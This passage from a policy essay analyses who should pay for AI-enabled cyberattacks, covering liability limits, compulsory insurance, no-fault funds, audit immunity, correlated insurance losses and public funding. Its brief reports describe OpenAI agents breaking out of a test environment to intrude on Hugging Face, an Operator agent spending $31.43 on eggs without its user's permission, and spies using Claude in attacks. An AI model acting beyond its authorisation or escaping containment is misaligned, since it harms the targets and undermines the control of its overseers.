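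Attackers get the same savings. They can also learn faster, according to the security executive Sergej Epp, whose argument the Clock summarises. An attacker finds out at once whether an exploit worked, so an AI system can try thousands of variations. A defender often can't tell whether an alert is real or a network is safe. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, is more hopeful. She told The Straits Times that AI was more valuable to defenders and let companies find ten times as many flaws, but that patching so many could cause problems.

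AI has helped less with repairing software flaws than with finding them. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not as good at creating patches as at exploiting flaws. An AI agent can write a patch in a few minutes, but even a perfect patch needs someone's permission to interrupt a hospital or payment system. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), David Chismon quotes an old maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A hospital's managers, for example, still have to agree on when to switch off the records system.

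The target that halves its risk with every $100,000 it spends illustrates, with invented numbers, how AI's effect on a target's costs can depend on whether the target can use AI too. Before AI, it spent $479,000 a year and had an expected loss of about $144,000, for a total cost of $623,000. Suppose AI doubles the chance of an attack getting through if the target spends nothing. A target that can't use AI should spend another $100,000 a year, which brings its risk back to where it was and its total cost to about $724,000. If AI also makes the target's own spending twice as effective, so that $50,000 halves the risk, it should spend only $340,000. Its expected loss then falls to $72,000 and its total cost to $412,000, which is about $211,000 less than before AI.

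## Insurance, ability to pay and public money

Some attacks will succeed however well the parties divide the work of preventing them, and a few could cost more than any one company owns. If the law put such a loss entirely on one developer, deployer or target, that company would go bankrupt and the victims would still bear most of the loss. This is a good reason not to make any single private party bear the whole cost, and to ask how much each party could pay and who would cover the rest.

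### When the loss is bigger than the firm

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, a tenth of the harm. A precaution that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $50 million, so the firm would not buy it.

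A penniless criminal is the extreme case of this problem, but a rich company is in a similar position if the possible loss is large enough. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. If the precaution cost $80 million instead, it would still save the firm only $50 million under strict liability, so the firm would not take it. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing, so spending $80 million would save it the whole $100 million. This weakens Weil's case for strict liability where losses could be enormous, unless something makes up for the firm's limited assets.

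Firms in this position also buy too little insurance. Full cover for the $100 billion loss would cost at least $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $100 million, and the rest of the premium would protect other people.

### What each party could pay

Anthropic's filings for its 2026 share sale show unusually clearly what a large developer could pay. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) lists a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the share price rose, and that cash flow was positive. The share sale then raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training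 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although existing shareholders had planned to sell some of the shares and keep that money.

A developer with $131 billion could cover the $3.09 billion that the Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth about 42 times. For attacks of the size seen so far, such a developer is not judgment-proof, and the threat of liability can work as intended. But it could not fully cover losses in the hundreds of billions, which *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests could follow if an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure failed.

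Cash on hand also overstates what victims could collect. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever remained. If the company had only the $131 billion, and owed victims $300 billion and suppliers $100 billion with equal priority, both groups would get about 33 cents on the dollar.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors it expected large and unpredictable claims if its agents caused harm while acting for users, and was unsure how far its contracts would protect it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that the company regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance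 may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* quotes its warning to investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage". Anthropic added that in a catastrophe, even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

These warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later complain of surprise. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing. Two other disclosures are more informative because they concern commitments and losses that already exist. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without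 limit. Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a sum about half the cost of the Change Healthcare attack.

Small deployers become judgment-proof at much lower losses. In the earlier example, a freight company could spend $520 a year on a clerk to approve its agent's riskier steps, which would prevent an average of $2,000 in losses at a supplier. If a court could take only $100,000 from the company, the approvals would reduce the damages it expects to pay by only $400 a year. That is less than they cost, so the company would leave them out even if the law made it liable for the full loss.

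An anonymous publisher of an open-weight model expects to pay nothing, whatever it owns, because nobody can sue a publisher they can't find. The law could require the websites that distribute models to accept only publishers who identify themselves and show that they have insurance. Courts could enforce this rule against Hugging Face, the best known of these sites, because it can be found and has some money. But a publisher who expected to be sued could avoid the sites by having users share the files directly with each other, and an honest research group that couldn't afford the premium would lose its easiest way to publish.

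### Compulsory insurance

Weil and colleagues propose making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI. In the example of the $10 billion firm, an insurer able to pay the full $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion a year. If the insurer halved the premium for taking the $200 million precaution, the firm would save at least $500 million a year and so would take it. The insurer's money takes the place of the assets the firm lacks. Car insurers similarly give safe drivers a discount.

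This works only if the firm would be liable for the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised the group for suggesting that insurance could make AI companies bear their costs without liability. A liability insurer pays what its client owes. If the economic-loss rule means a developer owes a hacked company nothing, the insurer has no reason to charge for that risk or ask about safeguards.

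The most serious objection is that insurers don't know enough about AI. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, which also published the paper by Weil and colleagues, argues that insurers are unlikely to model the risks accurately or get clients to take meaningful precautions. It cites insurers' attempt to play a similar role in cybersecurity as a warning. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both the same. The $200 million precaution would then save the firm nothing, since the insurer would pay for any disaster and the premium would not change. Compulsory insurance could therefore make the firm less careful than it would be without insurance.

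No insurer sells $100 billion of cover to one firm either. A requirement to carry $1 million of cover is more realistic and would suit the freight company. Its insurer wouldn't need a theory of how AI models behave to ask which passwords the agent can access.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's punitive damages for near misses are another way to deal with firms whose assets can't cover a catastrophe. If there were twenty near misses for every $100 billion catastrophe, the extra charge for each near miss would be $5 billion. The $10 billion firm could pay that once, but a second near miss would take the rest of its assets.

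The charge could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the Hugging Face intrusion had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a $10 billion disaster, the extra charge should be $10 million, but if the chance was one in a hundred, it should be $100 million. No jury could tell on present evidence which of these odds is right. Some states, including California, also do not let insurers pay punitive damages, which would limit how much insurance helps. Weil and colleagues expect insurers to cover near misses, but those states would have to change their rules to allow it.

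### A no-fault fund

A no-fault fund would collect money from AI companies and pay victims whether or not anyone was careless. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares the idea with the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A hacked clinic would only have to show that it had suffered a loss the fund covered. This would greatly help people attacked with a downloaded model, who may never learn which model it was. Victims might still have to show that the attacker used AI, since otherwise AI companies would be paying for all cybercrime.

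Haykel worries that companies will spend less on safety if a common fund pays for the harm. Suppose ten developers contribute equally and one of them considers the $40 million filter described earlier, which would prevent $60 million of damage. The filter would reduce its contribution by only $6 million, so it would not build it. Targets would also have less reason to defend themselves. The fund could charge each developer according to its record, but then somebody would have to trace attacks to particular models, which the fund was meant to make unnecessary.

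Haykel suggests a partial answer based on the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays when the responsible company cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from that company. A fund for AI attacks could pay the clinic within weeks and sue the developer a year later if evidence of carelessness emerged. The developer would still have a reason to take care, at least where attacks leave records. Contributions would need to be compulsory, because otherwise the safest developers would leave and the fund would have to charge the others more.

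### Immunity in return for audits

Some legislators would protect developers who accept outside scrutiny from lawsuits. Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to audit and certify developers. Certified developers would have a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers who publish detailed documentation from claims over errors that occur when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their systems.

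Neither bill would change developers' liability for hacking much. Ransomware gangs are not licensed professionals. Most losses from hacking are financial, so the economic-loss rule often protects developers already. Developers therefore have little reason to accept an expensive audit in return for protection they mostly have.

The main objection to immunity is that nobody yet knows which precautions are enough. Haykel gives the example of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 on eggs without its user's permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against this and had cleared the agent for limited release. With immunity, if an auditor misses a danger, the victims bear the loss and the developer has less reason to look for the danger itself. Haykel also fears that private auditors would compete for clients by being lenient, and that the attorney general would lack the expertise to notice.

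A narrower immunity would do less harm. It could block only claims by a developer's customers, who agreed to a contract, so most hacking victims could still sue. Alternatively, the law could cap damages, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for American nuclear accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cap equals the most insurance the nuclear industry can get and does nothing to limit the danger itself. Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, so a developer under similar rules could not avoid liability for poor security by blaming the hacker.

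The law could require audits instead of granting immunity in exchange for them, so no one would lose the right to sue. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, Ortutay reports.

### What insurers cover now

A typical cyber policy pays the targeted organisation for investigation, data recovery and lost income, up to a limit. Coverage seldom depends on whether the attacker used AI. Marks & Spencer received £100 million from its insurers after a cyberattack in 2025, about a third of what it had expected the attack to cost. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber cover when hackers stopped its production.

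The most important exclusion for AI-assisted attacks is the one for attacks backed by governments. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The spies who used Claude probably did far less damage than that, but a state that used an AI agent to shut down a power grid might cause that much.

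Liability policies, which pay what a business owes to other people, are less clear. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, describes "silent" cover, in which a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. She cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is silent, and a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said clients had already suffered AI-related losses. Silent cover can help victims, because courts usually interpret an unclear policy against the insurer that wrote it. But the insurer hasn't charged for the risk, so the premium gives a deployer no reason to restrict its agents.

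Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurance company, told Douglas that existing policies could absorb AI, much as society came to accept cars despite the accidents. She expects insurers to rewrite their policies only after a very large loss, and thinks such a loss will come soon.

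Developers have found it hard to buy much cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a tenth of what the Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth. The cover would also do little for OpenAI in the two suits over Hugging Face. It might pay for lawyers, but insurers seldom cover civil penalties, which California is seeking, and LASST wants a court order, which OpenAI couldn't satisfy with money.

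### Many losses at once

Insurers can cope with frequent losses if they happen independently. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects 100 claims, or $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average, is

L√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of clients, p is each client's chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss and ρ is the correlation between any two clients' losses. If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about $10 million. An insurer with $130 million could pay its claims in almost any year.

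If ρ rises to just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to $100 million. Adding more clients no longer helps, because the standard deviation grows as fast as total premiums.

In the extreme case, one flaw lets attackers into every client's network at once. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it always has to keep about $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium has to rise from about $10,000 a client to about $60,000, and many clients would reasonably go without insurance.

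Shared software already links companies' losses, as the flaws in PHP showed. AI agents may strengthen that link by letting one gang attack thousands of networks before anyone can patch them. Weil and colleagues add that many businesses' agents will depend on a few developers' models, so one fault could affect them all at once. An insurer that covered the developer, the deployers and the targets could receive three sets of claims for a single event.

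Governments sometimes cover losses that insurers can't. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, the American government shares insurers' largest losses from terrorism. A similar arrangement for cyberattacks would make cover cheaper. But unless the government charged for it, taxpayers would be subsidising companies that had neglected their defences. Britain did something similar when it guaranteed Jaguar Land Rover's £1.5 billion loan after a cyberattack, without having collected a premium.

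### Public money for shared defences

Public money can also prevent losses. The case for spending it is strongest where a lawsuit would achieve nothing, as with anonymous publishers of models and volunteers who maintain free software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, paid for an audit of PHP's core code in 2024. The auditors found 17 security problems, three of them serious, which the maintainers could then fix for every website that used the code. The budget covered only the most critical parts, and the audit did not prevent the emergency of October 2026, but it is hard to think of a private buyer for that work.

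Small organisations need a different kind of help, in the form of grants that cover part of the cost of security. Suppose monitoring a clinic's network costs $10,000 a year and prevents $20,000 of expected losses, of which $15,000 would fall on patients. The clinic would save only $5,000, so it won't buy the monitoring. A grant of slightly more than $5,000 would make the purchase worthwhile for the clinic and prevent $15,000 of expected losses to patients. Paying the full $10,000 would waste public money, because the clinic gets part of the benefit, and would leave it no reason to look for a cheaper supplier.

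Public funding can be unreliable. In April 2025, the American government contract that funds CVE, the catalogue of software flaws that defenders use worldwide, was within a day of expiring when officials extended it. Several governments should probably share the cost of a service this widely used, so that a budget dispute in one country can't close it.

### The $100 million request

Hugging Face tried to get a developer to pay directly for shared defences by asking OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents had done. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July, and Delangue had not sued. OpenAI later published a detailed technical report, which partly met the request for records.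 No law required it to provide the computing power.

Delangue justified the request by saying that the intrusion was the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and deserved an "unprecedented response". Some security researchers blamed OpenAI's failure to isolate its test environment. The Next Web points out that this disagreement affects what OpenAI owes. If the company made a mistake, it should pay for the damage, which was far less than $100 million. If agents in general have become a new kind of threat, the whole industry needs better defences, but then it is unclear why OpenAI alone should pay for them.

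Computing credits were also a doubtful form of payment. Computing power helps people find flaws, but the shortage is now mostly of people to check and repair them. Credits can't pay salaries, whereas $100 million in cash would pay about 670 engineers for a year at $150,000 each. Hugging Face also had an interest in the outcome, because its business depends on people building on its platform. A day after the request, it became a founding member of an alliance launched by the chipmaker Nvidia to promote open models for defence. OpenAI was not a member. An independent body would be better placed to decide whether the money should go to Hugging Face's users, PHP's maintainers or rural hospitals.

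A levy on all large developers would be fairer and more predictable than charging whichever one had the latest accident. The levy could be low. At 0.1% of revenue, it would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on the company's revenue of about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A discount for developers that passed independent tests of their safeguards and containment would give them a reason to be careful, which a flat levy would not.

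Developers should pay only part of the cost, because most of these defences also stop attacks that have nothing to do with AI. A quarter, or $100 million of a $400 million programme, is a rough starting point for their share, because IBM found that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled. Some of those breaches would have happened without AI, however, and the proportion has probably risen since the survey. Companies that sell products built on free software could reasonably pay much of the rest, since they have been getting the volunteers' work for free. Taxpayers would have to cover what remained, including defence against models whose publishers earn no revenue and so would owe no levy.
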